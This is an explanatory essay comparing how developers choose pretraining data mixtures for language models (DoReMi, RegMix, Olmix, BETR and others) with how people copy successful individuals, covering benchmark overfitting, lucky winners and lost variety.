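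The best-known proof linking evolution to this family of algorithms concerns genes. *Algorithms, games, and evolution* (Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, 2014) treats evolution in a sexually reproducing population as a repeated game in which the players are genes and each gene's strategies are its alleles, or variants. The derivation in the same four researchers' earlier *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (2012) assumes weak selection, meaning that all fitnesses lie between 1 − s and 1 + s for some very small s. Each allele's share then grows in proportion to 1 + s × its average advantage across the genetic partners it meets, which is a linear relative of DoReMi's rule. The model has no mutation.

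*Game changing mutation* disputes part of the connection, arguing that the algorithm does not approximate the replicator dynamics in the regime Chastain and colleagues study. The objection does not affect the result of Edhan and colleagues, which is an identity that holds for each update.

Olmix has no such update, since it fits a formula to proxy runs and solves for the best weights. But its solution has a similar form, because the search includes a penalty for straying from the natural distribution. At the best mixture, no small transfer of weight between two domains can improve the total of predicted loss and penalty. Setting the derivatives equal gives, wherever the limits on repetition don't bind,

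pⱼ ∝ qⱼ × exp(gⱼ/λ).

Here qⱼ is domain j's natural share, gⱼ is the rate at which the predicted benchmark loss falls as that domain's weight rises, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The natural distribution corresponds to the parent generation, and exp(gⱼ/λ) corresponds to fitness. If λ is 0.05 and moving one percentage point of the mixture from fiction to science would lower the average loss by 0.0005 bits per byte, then the ratio of science's weight to its natural share is 2.7 times the same ratio for fiction. Chen and colleagues don't present Olmix this way, but the formula follows from the problem they solve. The finished mixture must satisfy the formula, but the formula doesn't show how to reach that mixture, because each gⱼ depends on the other weights.

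*From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* (Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2018) describes a general version of this link. Both the replicator dynamics and the exponential update amount to maximizing accumulated payoff plus a bonus for keeping choices mixed.

How much follows from the shared formula is debatable. Barton, Novak and Paixão note in *Diverse forms of selection in evolution and computer science*, a commentary on the gene result, that researchers in computer science, statistics and economics have discovered the algorithm many times. A formula that fits so many processes is weak evidence that any two of them work alike. *Model 4* describes a similar problem with human copying. Copying good techniques and copying prosperous people produce nearly the same curve when technique alone determines prosperity, so researchers cannot tell from the curve which one people are doing.

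### Practising weak subjects

DoReMi matches the replicator formula step by step, but it is one of the methods described earlier that are least like copying the successful. A domain's fitness depends on how far the proxy model lags behind the reference model, which Xie and colleagues describe as headroom for improvement.

A hunter who followed this rule would compare himself with hunters of equal ability and practise the skill in which he was furthest behind, whether or not that skill brought in food.

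The feedback also differs. In a population with fixed fitnesses, the fittest type eventually replaces all the others, because becoming common does not make it less fit. In DoReMi, giving a domain more weight reduces the signal that raised its weight. People who copy the best-paid would see a similar effect if a fishing spot paid less as more people used it.

When DoReMi reweighted the Pile, it raised YouTube subtitles from 0.4% to 5.0% and philosophy papers from 0.3% to 2.7%, while cutting Wikipedia from 9.2% to 7.0%. Accuracy still improved on TriviaQA, one of the five test tasks, whose trivia questions are derived from Wikipedia. A developer tuning for that task would have had an obvious reason to raise Wikipedia's share. DoReMi does not use benchmark scores to calculate its weights, so they cannot result from fitting the mixture too closely to a benchmark, though they can still suit some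 purposes badly.

### Domains or proxy models as the demonstrators

For methods that do use benchmarks, the mixture can be compared to copying in two ways. The obvious one treats domains as demonstrators. The language model learns from science text as a novice learns from a hunter, and the developer directs the model towards the domains that seem most successful.

Unlike a hunter, a domain has no payoff of its own. A good hunter has already brought home meat before the novice starts watching, and Henrich and Broesch could weigh the catches of Fijian fishers without involving anyone who learned from them. By contrast, a developer credits a collection of science articles with the exam score of a model later trained on it, which is like choosing a teacher by the exam results of former pupils. That credit also depends on the rest of the mixture. Another thousand physics articles may help a model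 trained on little physics but do almost nothing for one trained on plenty.

This mapping remains useful for thinking about hitchhiking, since a domain, like a hunter, comes with many traits besides the one that matters.

In the closer mapping, the proxy models are the demonstrators, their mixtures are the trait to copy, and the developer is the learner. Each proxy has a measured score, which its mixture helped to produce. The developer sees which proxies did well and trains the large model on a similar mixture, much as the payoff-biased learner described by McElreath and colleagues chooses which of two people to copy.

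RegMix and Olmix differ from plain copying because they fit a formula to all the results, including the bad ones, and usually settle on a mixture that no proxy trained on. A developer who tries five mixtures by hand and keeps the best one, by contrast, is copying a winner. To do what RegMix and Olmix do, a novice would have to watch 75 hunters, work out how the catch varies with arrow length and departure time, and then hunt in a way that none of them did. The proxies also did not find their recipes by experience, since the developer assigned them.

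### Developers who copy developers

Research teams copy in a more literal sense, with other teams that have published good results as their demonstrators. Olmix, for example, has many borrowed parts. For most of their experiments, Chen and colleagues used DCLM, an existing corpus of web text, and divided it into 24 topics with WebOrganizer, a tool from another group. They adapted their formula from the data mixing laws of Ye and colleagues.

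Chen and colleagues were selective about what they took from earlier work. They compared six earlier methods and found that the papers often gave no reason for choices such as the number of proxy runs, which ranged from 4 to 512. Each paper proposed its own regression and reported that it fitted well. Chen and colleagues then tested the parts separately. They rejected RegMix's proxy size because, in their tests, the ranking from million-parameter models had a correlation of only 0.73 with the ranking from billion-parameter models, compared with more than 0.89 for proxies of at least 15 million parameters.

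Other teams have reused larger parts of a recipe. CLIMB, a 2025 method that builds on RegMix, uses the same decision-tree program and a similar way of sampling mixtures. It used 112 runs for 21 domains, while RegMix used 512 runs for 17. In Olmix's tests, the trees still fitted poorly with about as many runs as CLIMB used. A team can therefore carry a component from a successful recipe into a setting where its advantage is less certain. CLIMB's choice may still have been right, because its proxies were larger and it collected its runs in several rounds.

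### Four differences that affect the risks

People who copy the successful are known to follow lucky performers, adopt methods that don't suit their own situation, lose useful variety, and pick up traits that didn't contribute to the success. Four differences between the two cases affect whether developers are more or less prone to these mistakes than people who copy. No source cited so far makes this comparison, so these judgements are inferences from how the methods work.

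A developer can run controlled trials, whereas a novice hunter can only watch. The best hunter may have better arrows, stronger arms and a richer hunting ground, and the novice cannot vary these separately to see which ones matter. Even Barrett and colleagues could not rule out that their monkeys copied older animals rather than efficient techniques. The developer sets the mixture for each proxy run and keeps the model and training procedure the same, so a consistent difference in scores must come from the mixtures. The developer is therefore less likely to mistake a useless domain for a useful one.

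Trials protect against this only at the level of whole domains, because they cannot show which property of a domain's text raised the score. Within a domain, irrelevant traits can still be carried along with useful ones as easily as without trials. A team that adopts another team's published recipe without running its own trials is like a novice copying a successful expert, unable to tell which parts of the recipe matter.

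A developer makes one decision for the whole training run, whereas thousands of people in Schlag's population decide separately, each from one observation. Many of them are wrong on any given day, but the population shifts slowly, by about three percentage points in the hunting example, and the other behaviours remain available.

The developer has far better evidence than any single hunter. Pooling dozens of runs reduces the influence of a lucky one, as do RegMix's averaging over 100 mixtures and Olmix's penalty, so a careful developer should be fooled by luck less often than an individual imitator. When luck does mislead the developer, the mistake affects everything the model reads, and there are no neighbours with different habits to learn from. Loss of variety is also more likely, because a search without a penalty or a cap can remove a domain in a single decision, whereas imitation would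 take many rounds to eliminate a behaviour.

A developer who raises a domain's weight gets more of everything in it, whereas the capuchins could adopt a way of biting fruit without adopting anything else from the monkey that introduced it. Human learners may also copy a successful person wholesale, but they can still choose to leave out a trait such as a shaved head. A model in pretraining can't make that choice, which makes hitchhiking more likely.

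Smaller domains would help, but they would require more proxy runs. Under Olmix's rule, 64 domains need 195 runs, and 1,000 would need 3,003. *Model 4* suggests a similar reason why people copy successful individuals as a whole: they may lose more by working out which traits matter than by copying some useless ones. Even with 1,000 domains, each would still contain many documents with many properties.

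A hunter who copies a bad technique goes hungry and can then drop it. The capuchins and chimpanzees in the earlier experiments relied mostly or entirely on their own results. These payoffs are crude, but they occur whether or not anyone measures them. A language model in pretraining receives no payoff from the benchmark. The developer sees the score, which covers only what the developer chose to test.

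Misjudging success is less of a problem with a benchmark score than with visible prosperity, because the developer can repeat the measurement and reputation doesn't affect it. But if a mixture damages something the tests don't measure, nothing in the procedure corrects it, so side effects are more likely to go unnoticed than they are for a learner who lives with the results.

People can also copy one another's idea of success. McElreath and colleagues note that this can lead to a runaway process, in which preferences for the traits people judge successful become increasingly exaggerated. *Model 4* uses the example of someone who copies both a footballer's tattoo and his liking for tattoos, so that the next generation admires and acquires even more of them. Something similar could happen if developers adopted a rival's benchmarks together with the mixture that scored well on them, since they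 would then judge each new mixture by a test that already favours its kind of text. Developers can prevent this by adding a different test, provided they have reason to suspect that one is missing.

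## What benchmark success rewards and what it leaves out

Developers define success exactly, as a formula applied to a list of questions, while people who copy a prosperous neighbour may have only a vague idea of what they count as success. The formula is usually bits per byte on the correct answer, averaged over tasks, so a domain gains weight when training on it makes those answers more probable. Because the definition is exact, researchers can work out what the score rewards and test what happens to abilities that are not on the list.

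### Predicting the reference answer

Suppose a benchmark includes the question "What is the capital of Australia?", with the reference answer "Canberra". One model gives Canberra a probability of 1/16 and Sydney 1/8. A second model, trained on a different mixture, gives Canberra 1/8 and Sydney 1/2. The second model scores better, at 0.375 bits per byte instead of 0.5, because the formula uses only the probability of the reference answer. The score doesn't reflect that the second model rates Sydney four times as likely as Canberra, while the first rates it only twice as likely.

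Counting correct answers instead would mark both models wrong, but it hardly distinguishes small proxy models on hard questions. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research that found bits per byte correlated with benchmark performance across many abilities and model families, so cases like the Canberra one should matter little over thousands of questions.

The wording of the reference answer also affects the score. In code and mathematics, a model gets no credit for a solution that differs from the reference, even if it is equally good. Text written in the style of the reference solutions can therefore gain weight in the mixture even if it teaches no more programming than other text.

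When averaging, Chen and colleagues chose to count each part of a large benchmark, and each programming language, as a separate task. A benchmark with many parts therefore influences the mixture more than one with a single part, regardless of their importance.

Some behaviour has no reference answer. A model's answers may express uncertainty or hide it, and they may mention or omit the interests of animals when someone asks about farming. A new data mixture could change such habits a great deal without changing the benchmark score.

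Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, looked at how far benchmark scores follow something as simple as vocabulary. They counted how often each word occurs in a training corpus and in a benchmark, and calculated

−Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w),

where Q(w) is the word's share of the benchmark and P(w) its share of the corpus. This is the average number of bits it takes to encode a word of the benchmark with a code designed for the corpus. It is lowest when the two use words in the same proportions.

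They then trained models with 3.36 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens from each of three web collections. FineWeb-Edu consists of pages that a classifier rated as educational, while DCLM and the older C4 cover the web more broadly. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model picks which of several sentences best continues a description of an everyday activity.

| Training corpus | ARC-Easy: bits per word | ARC-Easy: accuracy | HellaSwag: bits per word | HellaSwag: accuracy |
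|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 11.19 | 73.7% | 11.21 | 46.6% |
| DCLM | 11.55 | 70.2% | 11.06 | 48.5% |
| C4 | 11.65 | 60.8% | 11.04 | 49.0% |

The corpora rank in opposite orders on the two benchmarks, and the word counts predict both rankings. The measure did not predict results on tests of grammar, arithmetic or languages other than English. The models may also be doing more than matching words, because a corpus with the vocabulary of school science usually contains school science. Kim and colleagues conclude that such scores partly reflect shared vocabulary, as well as the abilities the benchmarks are meant to test.

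### Two benchmarks, two mixtures

If different benchmarks favour different text, optimizing for each should produce a different mixture. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) compared such mixtures in *Organize the Web*, using WebOrganizer, the tool that later supplied Olmix's topics.

WebOrganizer labels every web page with one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. The topic is what the page is about, and the format is what kind of page it is, such as a news article, a product page or a tutorial. The researchers wrote the definitions, had a language model with 405 billion parameters label tens of thousands of pages, and trained small classifiers to imitate it. They then used the classifiers to label a corpus of 200 billion tokens. A page's topic is a weak predictor of its format, so the two labels divide the corpus in different ways.

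The researchers targeted HellaSwag and MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They trained 512 proxy models on different mixtures of topics and another 512 on different mixtures of formats. Each model had 50 million parameters and trained on a billion tokens. As in RegMix, they used decision trees to predict the score from the mixture. The score was bits per byte on the correct answer, after a prompt with five solved examples. In the search, they capped each domain at 6.5 times its share of the corpus so that the final models would not run out of pages.

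This table compares half of the topics. The last column is the mixture for the average of the two tasks.

| Topic | Share of corpus | Mixture for MMLU | Mixture for HellaSwag | Mixture for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 26.3% | 2.3% | 25.5% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.0% | 5.1% | 7.1% |
| Politics | 7.9% | 9.6% | 5.5% | 9.1% |
| History | 2.3% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| Crime and law | 3.1% | 5.7% | 2.1% | 3.8% |
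| Religion | 4.8% | 3.7% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Literature | 4.9% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Finance and business | 7.5% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| Home and hobbies | 5.9% | 1.1% | 16.5% | 10.9% |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3% | 0.1% | 12.3% | 4.5% |
| Social life | 4.8% | 0.1% | 6.1% | 5.1% |
| Fashion and beauty | 2.4% | 0.0% | 4.8% | 1.1% |

The MMLU mixture reassigns about 41% of the training tokens, compared with about 13% in the Olmix experiment. Its science share is close to the 26.7% limit, so that share might have been even higher without the limit.

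In a run of 29 billion tokens, text about social life, which covers family, friends, relationships and community, falls from about 1.4 billion tokens to about 30 million. As with fiction in the earlier example, this can happen just because other text improves benchmark scores more.

Optimizing the mixture for HellaSwag favours text about sport and housework. Tutorials rise from 3.6% of the corpus to 20.2%, while academic writing falls from 2.7% to 1.9%. Optimizing for MMLU raises academic writing to 16.8% and tutorials only to 5.3%. The origin of the questions probably explains much of this. Many HellaSwag passages come from WikiHow, a website of how-to guides, and WebOrganizer's definition of a tutorial gives WikiHow pages as an example.

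Other target tasks produced different mixtures. Those for coding tasks favoured pages about software development, and only the mixture for Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, greatly increased the share of entertainment pages. Wettig and colleagues conclude that "data quality" depends on the task. They also warn that the predicted mixtures are sensitive to noise and may not carry over to larger models, so the smaller differences in the table deserve little weight.

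Literature, which in this scheme includes philosophy and linguistics, loses about two thirds of its share under either target. Adding a second benchmark brought back text about home life and friendship, because it helps with HellaSwag, but did not bring back literature. The shares of politics and religion change much less than that of science. These shares measure only the amount of text on a subject, so they cannot show whether the political or religious views in the mixture changed.

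### What the mixtures gained and lost

Wettig and colleagues tested the mixtures by training models with about a billion parameters on 29 billion tokens each. They also combined the two kinds of label by multiplying the chosen shares. For example, if science gets 25% and tutorials get 20%, science tutorials get 5%, unless too few exist.

The accuracies below include Social IQa, a set of questions about how people feel and act in everyday situations. The average covers nine benchmarks.

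| Mixture | MMLU | HellaSwag | Social IQa | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged corpus | 30.3 | 57.5 | 49.9 | 51.6 |
| Topics for MMLU | 32.3 | 52.7 | 48.8 | 52.1 |
| Topics for HellaSwag | 30.1 | 60.1 | 47.6 | 51.2 |
| Topics for both | 31.4 | 56.2 | 47.8 | 53.7 |
| Topics and formats for both | 32.7 | 60.1 | 49.3 | 54.6 |

Some gains carried over to similar benchmarks. The topic mixture for MMLU raised the ARC-Easy score from 62.2 to 70.2, a larger gain than on MMLU itself. It also lowered the HellaSwag score by 4.8 points, so a developer who looked only at exam questions would have missed a clear loss in predicting everyday events.

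The losses on Social IQa are harder to interpret. The lowest score in the table belongs to the HellaSwag topic mixture, which has more text about family and friends than the original corpus, so a lack of such text does not easily explain the losses. Wettig and colleagues report no error bars. When Kim and colleagues repeatedly trained a model of similar size, its average score on four benchmarks, including Social IQa, varied by about a point. The combined mixture's loss of 0.6 is well within that range, and even a loss of 2.3 on a single benchmark is weak evidence.

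Social IQa may also be a poor measure of social knowledge. Kim and colleagues compared models trained on three corpora. Their scores differed by 13 points on ARC-Easy, but all three models scored between 42.0 and 42.7 on Social IQa. If such different corpora hardly affect the result, a stable score does not prove that a model has kept its social knowledge.

As a broader measure, Wettig and colleagues tested how well each model predicted ordinary pages from the original corpus. The tuned models did better on the benchmarks but slightly worse on this test. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among (lower is better), was 12.1 for the unchanged corpus, 12.6 for the combined mixture for both tasks, and 13.0 for the combined mixture for MMLU alone.

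A developer can arrive at a similar mixture without explicitly targeting a benchmark. FineWeb-Edu's classifier rates how educational a page is. Wettig and colleagues found that selecting pages with it raised the share of science from 4.1% to 15.8% and history from 2.3% to 9.0%, and lowered social life from 4.8% to 1.3%. They then ignored the ratings and drew pages at random in the same proportions of topics and formats. This alone produced 73% of the classifier's gain on MMLU and 84% of its average gain. Much of the gain from selecting for "educational quality" therefore comes from a change of mixture that helps models answer exam questions.

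### Moral and cultural content in an exam benchmark

MMLU, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020 as *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, covers more than science. Two of its 57 subjects concern morality, and together they make up about 9% of its 14,042 test questions.

The 346 questions on moral disputes cover subjects such as euthanasia and punishment, and many ask what a particular philosopher argues. Each of the 895 questions on moral scenarios describes two short situations in the first person and asks in which of them the speaker does something clearly wrong "according to ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020". The answer choices are combinations such as "Wrong, Not wrong".

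A model can answer these questions without endorsing American standards, just as a visitor can learn which gestures the locals find rude. But the score rewards predicting the moral judgments of one country at one time, and text that makes those judgments more probable helps its domain gain weight in the training mixture. A developer who optimizes for a knowledge benchmark can therefore select for a moral standard without meaning to.

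The effect on bits per byte is probably small. "Not wrong, Wrong" is 16 bytes long. A model that has learned the format from the examples but guesses among the four combinations needs two bits for the answer, or 0.125 bits per byte. Learning every American verdict perfectly would save only that much on this subject, which is a small part of the average. Wettig and colleagues also tuned their mixtures on questions outside the test set and report only one overall MMLU score, so it is unknown how much moral questions influenced their mixture.

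Annotators for *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) examined a sample of MMLU questions and found that 28% required culturally sensitive knowledge. Among the questions that required geographical knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe.

Tuning a mixture to MMLU could favour text about those regions, but nobody has shown that it does. WebOrganizer's labels could not show it, because a single history domain, which includes geography, covers every part of the world. That domain's share nearly tripled in the MMLU mixture, but the search could not weight regions separately within it.

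### Selecting pages that resemble the questions

Domains are a blunt tool for matching a benchmark. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that picks individual documents instead. The method is benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR, and it works as follows:

1. A program converts more than 14,000 benchmark questions with their answers, and a sample of ten million web documents, into lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar content.
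2. Each benchmark item ranks all the sampled documents by similarity. A document's score is the best rank that any item gives it, so it needs to resemble only one question closely.
3. A simple classifier learns to tell the top 10% of these documents from the rest, and then rates every document in the full collection.
4. Developers keep the best-rated documents, normally 10% of all tokens.

The researchers used training questions rather than test questions, and they filtered one of their two collections to remove passages that overlapped with the test questions. The selected documents are not copies of the benchmark, since even the top-ranked ones had a similarity of only about 0.5 to their closest benchmark item, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

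The method gives tight control over which benchmark improves. A model of about seven billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens of unfiltered text scored 27.4% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 56.1% on HellaSwag. Selecting data for MMLU alone raised the MMLU score to 53.0% but lowered the HellaSwag score to 50.8%. Selecting for HellaSwag alone raised the HellaSwag score to 61.5% and the MMLU score only to 28.7%.

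In the main test, the researchers trained models of the same size on 1.4 trillion tokens. They aimed BETR at either ten commonly used benchmarks or 39 others, and tested every model on both groups. For comparison, they used DCLM-Baseline, an existing filter. Its developers had tried several sets of example documents and compared the benchmark results, though they had not matched documents to benchmark questions.

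| Training text | Average on the ten | Average on the 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 63.3 | 44.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |

The model whose training data was selected for the ten standard benchmarks scored best on them but did no better than the unfiltered model on the other 39. DCLM-Baseline is a fairer comparison for it than the model that scored 46.4, whose data was selected for those 39. DCLM-Baseline scored 2.1 points higher on the 39 than the model aimed at the ten, without aiming at the 39 directly.

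The average also combines gains in some categories with a loss in another. Compared with unfiltered training, selecting data for the ten target benchmarks improved the model's results on the other benchmarks for commonsense, language, reading and world knowledge. But the model lost 1.7 points on symbolic problems, such as arithmetic and logic puzzles, and because these make up 15 of the 39 benchmarks, the loss cancelled the gains. None of the ten targets mainly tests arithmetic or logic, so documents that helped with those skills were unlikely to be selected.

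On Nemotron-CC, a second collection of web text, the same approach beat unfiltered training on the 39, by 48.5 to 45.0, but scored about two points below DCLM-Baseline. Heavy targeting therefore did not always produce a worse model than unfiltered training, but in both collections it led to lower general performance than a less direct filter.

The researchers regard this as an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For the first three models in the table, a higher score on the ten tasks goes with a higher score on the 39, so the ten serve as a rough guide to general ability. The fourth model has the highest score on the ten and ties for the lowest on the 39. Its 66.5 still accurately measures its performance on those ten tasks but is no longer much of a guide to its performance on the rest.

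Something similar could happen in a camp of hunters that judged everyone by a yearly archery contest. At first, the best archers might also be the best hunters. Once people copied the winners and practised for the contest, the camp could end up with excellent archers who were poor at tracking. None of these papers makes the comparison, but both problems start when selection uses a sign of success that covers only part of what people want.

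### Whether more benchmarks solve the problem

The same paper contains a reply to this worry. A developer can aim at many different benchmarks, in the hope that text useful for all of them is useful in general. Training on the data selected for the 39 benchmarks gave a score of 65.0 on the ten standard ones, although none of those ten had influenced the selection. That is 1.7 points above training on unfiltered data and about level with DCLM-Baseline.

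The variety of targets seems to matter. The researchers added the 39 targets gradually, in two random orders, and measured the result on the ten. Going from one target to five brought no improvement, but results then rose steadily up to the full 39.

But the good average includes some losses. The model aimed at the 39 benchmarks scored 58.3 on HellaSwag, compared with 60.5 for unfiltered training. On PIQA, which tests practical household tasks, it scored 79.4 instead of 80.7. According to curves the researchers fitted to hundreds of smaller runs, training on the selected text would take about twice as much computation as training on unfiltered text to reach the same PIQA score. Both benchmarks cover the kind of everyday subjects that Wettig and colleagues' MMLU mixture also pushed out.

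The number of benchmarks is thus an unreliable guide to how much they cover. The 39 include 15 symbolic tests, eight on reading, eight on commonsense, and four each on language and world knowledge. One of the 39, BBQ, tests for social bias in a model's answers. The same number of benchmarks with more practical questions might have led to the text needed for PIQA being kept.

It is also uncertain what the selection rewards. In another experiment, the researchers aimed BETR at existing bodies of text instead of benchmarks, and again tested the models on the ten:

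| What the selected documents resemble | Average on the ten |
|---|---|
| No selection | 56.0 |
| Computer code from GitHub | 52.3 |
| English Wikipedia | 55.9 |
| StackExchange questions and answers | 56.3 |
| Simple explanations from Reddit and chatbot instructions | 60.2 |
| DM Mathematics, a set of school maths problems | 60.4 |
| The 39 benchmarks | 60.9 |

Subject matter does not explain these results. Documents that resembled school maths problems helped almost as much as those matched to 39 benchmarks, although most of the ten tests contain no mathematics. Documents that resembled an encyclopedia did not help at all. A question-and-answer format does not seem to explain the results either, because StackExchange has that format and added almost nothing. As with whole domains, the developer cannot tell which property of the text raised the scores.

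Larger models may need less of this selection. On Nemotron-CC, the researchers estimated that the best share of text to keep rises from about 3% for small training runs to 30% for runs with a thousand times as much computation. They suggest that lighter filtering, combined with varied targets, could reduce the conflict between benchmark performance and other abilities. They experimented only on English text and did not test whether the differences persist after post-training.

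### A second test on tasks outside the target

Kim and colleagues ran a similar test with their measure of vocabulary. They combined the words of seven benchmarks, including ARC-Easy, HellaSwag and PIQA, then removed the documents that pulled the corpus furthest from those word frequencies, keeping 20%. They used four other benchmarks, including Social IQa, to check abilities outside the target. They trained every model three times with different random settings, which makes small differences easier to judge than in most of this research.

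For comparison, they drew documents at random, and also used DSIR, an older method that selects documents by short word sequences. These are the results for models with 3.33 billion parameters, trained on 70 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu:

| Selection of documents | Seven targeted benchmarks | Four other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.8 | 44.9 |
| DSIR | 62.8 | 43.4 |
| Vocabulary filter | 64.6 | 45.6 |

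The vocabulary filter improved the targeted average by 1.8 points. Its gain of 0.8 points on the other four benchmarks is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs. On DCLM, the targeted gain was larger, at about four points for the smaller of two model sizes, and scores on the other benchmarks again stayed close to those from random selection.

As in the BETR experiments, gains were concentrated on the target benchmarks. But the vocabulary filter raised scores on the seven targets without clearly lowering them on the other four, whereas DSIR did worse than random selection on those four in every setting. When Kim and colleagues gave BETR the same seven targets, it gained on them and lost on the others. How much a method lowers scores outside its targets therefore depends on how it selects documents as well as on which benchmarks it targets. The researchers attribute much of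 DSIR's shortfall to a preference for documents of a certain length, which was unrelated to the benchmarks.

However, the four other benchmarks were fairly close to the target. Their word frequencies overlap with those of the seven by 60%, about as much as each of the seven overlaps with the rest of its group. All four are also short English tests of language, reading or commonsense. None of them tests arithmetic or logic, the abilities on which BETR lost most, and a filter that matches everyday vocabulary might well do worse on those.

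## Lucky winners, poor transfer and lost variety

Even if a benchmark covered everything a developer cared about, choosing the mixture with the best score could go wrong. The winning proxy model may have scored best by chance, or its mixture may not suit a much larger model. Developers who always build on the top-scoring mixture may also stop trying alternatives that would have led to better ones. People who copy successful people face the same risks, which researchers have studied largely with mathematical models and simulations.

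### Why top performers are often lucky

A hunter's catch depends on both skill and luck. The hunter with the biggest catch of the day has probably had more luck than most, so a novice who judges him by that catch will overestimate his skill. *A normative theory of luck* reviews several models of this effect. In one from 1977, competition has already removed the weak performers, so everyone left is highly skilled and the differences in their results mostly reflect luck.

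Denrell and Liu (2012) go further in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, with a model in which the very best results can be a sign of lower ability. Exceptional success in the model tends to come from exceptional circumstances, especially those in which early luck can outweigh skill because success leads to more success.

In a made-up example, 50 hunters work open country and 50 work a forest. In the forest, an early kill lets a hunter buy better dogs, which lead to more kills. The open-country hunters are more skilled and average 22 animals a year, with a standard deviation of 2. The forest hunters average 20, but the dogs raise their standard deviation to 6. The best of 50 results from a bell curve is typically about 2.25 standard deviations above the average, so the best open-country hunter takes 26 or 27 animals and the best forest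 hunter takes 33 or 34. A novice who copies the hunter with the most kills will nearly always copy someone from the less skilled group.

Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) describe a simple model in which the average skill of those who survive selection rises in the first rounds but can fall in later ones.

Novices may also hear mainly about the successes. *Moonshots, Investment Booms, and Selection Bias in the Transmission of Cultural Traits* (Hirshleifer and Plotkin, 2021) models firms that decide one after another whether to adopt or reject a course of action. Large successes attract more attention than small successes or failures, and the firms do not account for this. This mistake, which the paper calls selection neglect, makes the firms too optimistic and produces booms in adoption, some of which never collapse.

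Published data mixtures could mislead developers in the same way. Suppose 100 teams each compare a new recipe with a standard one, and every new recipe is in fact no better or worse. If a team publishes only when its recipe wins by more than one standard deviation of the noise, about 16 teams will publish, and their average reported gain will be about 1.5 standard deviations. Developers would read about those 16 gains but wouldn't see the other 84 results.

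### The best of a hundred equal mixtures

The same thing can happen inside a single project. Two proxies trained on the same mixture will score slightly differently, because their starting parameters and the order of their training text are usually random.

Suppose a developer tests 100 equally good mixtures, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of s. A single score has only a 0.6% chance of being more than 2.5s too high, but there is a 46% chance that at least one of the 100 is, and on average the best score is about 2.5s too high. The average excess would be 1.5s with 10 mixtures and 3.2s with 1,000, so testing more mixtures makes the apparent winner look more impressive even when all the mixtures are equally good.

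Real mixtures do differ. If their true scores vary as much as the noise does, half of the winner's apparent lead is real. The developer should still choose the winner, but should expect only half the improvement. Training several proxies on each mixture makes the scores more reliable:

| How the developer spends 100 proxy runs | Winner's apparent lead over the average mixture | Its real lead |
|---|---|---|
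| 100 mixtures, one run each | 3.5s | 1.8s |
| 25 mixtures, four runs each | 2.2s | 1.8s |

In this example, repeating the runs hardly changes how good the chosen mixture is, because the developer measures each mixture better but tests fewer of them. But it gives the developer a much more accurate estimate of what the mixture will achieve. A novice can't do this, because a hunter can't repeat the same day under the same conditions.

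Developers also have the advantage that they normally train all the proxies at the same size and on the same amount of text, so luck should affect every score about equally. Luck still exaggerates the top proxy's score, but there is no reason to think that its mixture is worse than average, unlike in the case of the best hunter from the forest.

Methods such as Olmix reduce the noise further by fitting one formula to all the runs. In ordinary linear regression with three runs for every unknown, the typical error in a fitted value is about 0.58s instead of s. Olmix's formula is not linear, so this figure is only a guide.

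Chen and colleagues compared their log-linear formula with other methods, including copying the winner, which means using the best-scoring mixture from the proxy runs unchanged. When fitted to 128 proxy runs, the formula led to a better billion-parameter model than any of the alternatives.

### When the best prediction is not the best mixture

A fitted formula can also produce lucky winners. Its errors make some mixtures look better than they are, and a search for the best prediction tends to pick one of them. The errors are usually largest for mixtures unlike any that the proxies trained on, so the most extreme predictions, like the forest hunters' results, are often the least reliable.

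Chen and colleagues tested this by choosing mixtures in four ways. The first used an exact solver to find the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. The second and third added a penalty for departing from the natural distribution, with strengths of 0.01 and 0.05. The fourth sampled candidate mixtures around the natural distribution, as RegMix does, and searched among them.

As expected, both versions with a penalty had worse predicted scores than the exact solver, and the stronger penalty had the worse score of the two. But when the researchers trained billion-parameter models on the mixtures, the stronger penalty gave the best result. They attribute this to noise in the fitted formulas and in going from small models to large ones. The sampled search performed poorly, so searching less thoroughly was not enough to avoid the problem.

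The penalty helps because it rules out large changes to the mixture unless the predicted gain is also large. A cautious novice might likewise ignore a rumour of a slightly better hunting ground a week's walk away. However, the setting of 0.05 was itself chosen because it scored best of the four tested. The top scorer among four equally good options will look about one standard deviation better than it is, so its advantage may be smaller than it appears.

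Early luck could also persist in Olmix, though Chen and colleagues do not discuss the risk in these terms. When developers add new domains and reuse the old ratios, they keep any excess weight that a topic received because of noise in the first search. Reuse lost little in the test over five changes to the corpus, where keeping all the unaffected ratios preserved 95% of the improvement from searching afresh each time.

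### When a good method fails for the copier

A technique may work well for one person and badly for someone who copies it. Crema and Lake (2015), in *Cultural Incubators and Spread of Innovation*, give the example of a hunter's arrowhead. The number of animals he kills depends on his bow, strength, skill and knowledge of the prey as well as his arrowhead, so two hunters with identical arrowheads will have different results.

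*The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019) models a similar problem in research. Its simulations contain 100 laboratories, and students of the most successful ones start new ones. Conservative laboratories succeed at 80% of their projects and earn one unit of credit each time. Risky laboratories succeed less often but earn more when they do, and each has its own success rate. Students of a risky laboratory also take risks, but they may or may not inherit its success rate.

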